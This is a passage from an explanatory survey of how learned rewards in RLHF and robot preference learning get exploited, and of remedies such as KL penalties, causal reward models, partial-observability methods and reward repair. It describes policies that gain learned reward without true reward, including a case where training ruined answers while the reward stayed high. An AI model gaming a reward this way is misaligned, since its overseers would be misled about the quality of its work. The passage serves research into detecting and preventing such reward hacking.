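Whether a KL penalty is enough also depends on how often the learned reward has very large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare, policies can reach arbitrarily high true reward under a weak enough penalty. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies get an arbitrarily high learned reward with no more true reward than the starting policy.

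For example, suppose a starting policy makes errors of size x or more with probability 1/x². Moving just 0.1% of the probability to responses with errors of a million or more raises the average learned reward by at least 1,000, but the KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.02. If the errors were normally distributed, such responses would be so improbable that moving any noticeable probability to them would make the KL divergence far too large. Kwa and colleagues found that the reward models they measured were consistent with light tails, but they warn that future reward models may not be.

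A developer can also refit the reward as the agent changes, instead of restraining the agent. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to labelled responses that the current policy is more likely to write than the original policy was. This significantly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks without new labels. But reweighting needs labelled examples of the relevant behaviour, so it can't help if no one has labelled route 10.

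### Telling the learner which features matter

A causal reward model tries to separate the features that cause a preference from those that merely accompany it. Some methods do this by changing the data. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes two such methods. RRM adds examples that break the link between a superficial feature and the label, and CROME creates examples by changing a feature that should matter. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) uses ties for a similar purpose. If two answers are equally good but one is much longer, a tie is evidence that length has no value in itself. The method selects the ties that should most reduce reliance on the misleading feature.

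In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) had the judge give a reason with each label. A simulated robot arm had to pick up, push, pull or place the larger of two cubes. In the training data for each task, the larger cube was always the same colour, so size and colour explained the labels equally well. The test swapped the colours.

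The ReCouPLe method turns each run and each reason, such as "the cube is larger", into a list of numbers. It splits the run's numbers into a part along the direction of the reason and a part at right angles to it. Training requires the part along the reason to explain the preference. In the stricter version, the other part must contribute equally to both runs.

The table shows accuracy on the Pick task when the network received exact measurements. The two methods in the lower rows trained on Pick and Place together.

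| Method | Original colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fit to Pick alone | 98% | 54% |
| Ordinary fit to both tasks | 95% | 60% |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 99% | 82% |

Doubling the number of comparisons to 2,000 per task raised ReCouPLe's accuracy after the swap to 91%, while the ordinary methods improved only slightly between 200 and 2,000 comparisons. When only a quarter of the labels came with reasons, ReCouPLe still reached 78%. Agents trained offline on its rewards also succeeded more often after the swap than agents trained on ordinary learned rewards.

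Some of the benefit came from combining tasks. The larger cube was red in Pick and Pull but blue in Push and Place, so colour could not explain all four sets of labels at once. With image inputs, an ordinary reward fitted to Pull alone got 5% of pairs right after the swap. One fitted to all four tasks, without any reasons, got 59% right, and ReCouPLe got 98%. A program supplied all the reasons in these experiments, and they were always relevant, but Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that people's reasons may be unreliable or costly to collect.

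Other causal models are designed to find the right features without this extra information. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, which divides a language model's internal representation of a response into two parts. It computes the reward from only the "causal" part. A second network is trained to predict preferences from the other part, and training removes from that part the information that makes those predictions possible.

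They compared it with an ordinary reward model and with GoalRM and InfoRM, two earlier methods for learning better representations. The table gives results on five mathematics datasets that the reward models had not trained on.

| Reward model | Preference accuracy | Correct answers after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
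| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

Before reinforcement learning, the language model answered 80.0% of questions correctly. InfoRM predicted preferences almost as well as the ordinary reward model, but training the language model with InfoRM ruined its answers while the learned reward stayed high. CausalRM avoided this failure, although it beat GoalRM by only about one point.

In another test, the researchers added the words "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of the preferred training responses and 20% of the rejected ones. The ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points of accuracy on test data from the same source, and CausalRM lost 1.7. In about 4% of training pairs, the phrase appeared only in the rejected response, so the labels contained some evidence against relying on it. CausalRM's loss does not directly distinguish causes of preferences from other predictors. It keeps information that predicts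 preferences, and a phrase that appeared in every preferred response and no rejected one would predict them perfectly.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, prove that a learner can identify the relevant hidden factors without measuring the misleading ones. Their proof relies on assumptions about how those factors generate the text, which are hard to check for real preference data.

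### Inferring what the inputs leave out

None of these methods would help the Feeding robot if its inputs contained no information about the food. But a learner may be able to infer something about hidden conditions from earlier events. Suppose the spoon reaches the mouth in two runs, but the arm tilted sharply on the way in one of them. A reward network that receives only the current moment's inputs has to give both the same reward, although the food has probably fallen off in the run with the tilt.

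*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses a learner that uses the whole history to estimate the probability of each hidden state, then averages the reward across states, weighted by those probabilities. If a full spoon is worth 10 and an empty one 0, a 90% chance that the spoon is full makes the step worth 9.

They prove a three-part bound on the error in the learned reward. The first part shrinks as comparisons accumulate. The second comes from mistakes in the learner's model of the environment, and more comparisons don't remove it. The third is a bias from the regularisation that keeps the estimate stable. The proof requires a finite set of hidden states and an environment in which the influence of earlier estimates fades quickly enough. Their experiments are synthetic and don't train agents on the learned rewards,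 so we don't yet know whether the approach would prevent the spilled food.

### Collecting comparisons that separate the features

Changing the training data can solve problems that a better network can't. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated labellers who judged either helpfulness or harmlessness, on two corresponding types of prompt. They varied how often the labeller's goal matched the prompt type during training, then tested the reward models on mismatched cases, such as a labeller judging the helpfulness of responses to a harmful request.

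| Training pairs where goal and prompt type match | Ordinary model | Separate output for each goal | Separate outputs, with training to hide the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The causally inspired designs helped when the training data contained some mismatched cases, but did slightly worse than the ordinary model when it contained none. Adding mismatched cases helped all three models.

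For robots, the corresponding remedy is to show the judge behaviour that breaks the misleading correlation, such as a spoon that moves past the mouth. A researcher who knows the correlation can stage such runs. Otherwise, the optimised agent can reveal it, because optimisation leads the agent to behaviour whose learned reward is too high. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, works this way and corrected their proxy rewards well enough to train good new agents.

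Tien and colleagues also tried iterative queries, without success. In each round, they sampled ten runs from the latest agent, compared them with one another and with the original runs, and updated both the reward and the agent. After 50 rounds, the learned reward still had a very low test error and the agent still performed poorly. They describe this as a preliminary test, and it covered only one schedule. It started from a reward and an agent that had already gone wrong and adjusted both a little in each round. Reward repair instead pairs the agent's runs with a reference policy and learns a separate correction. No experiment has compared the two procedures on the same task, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters.
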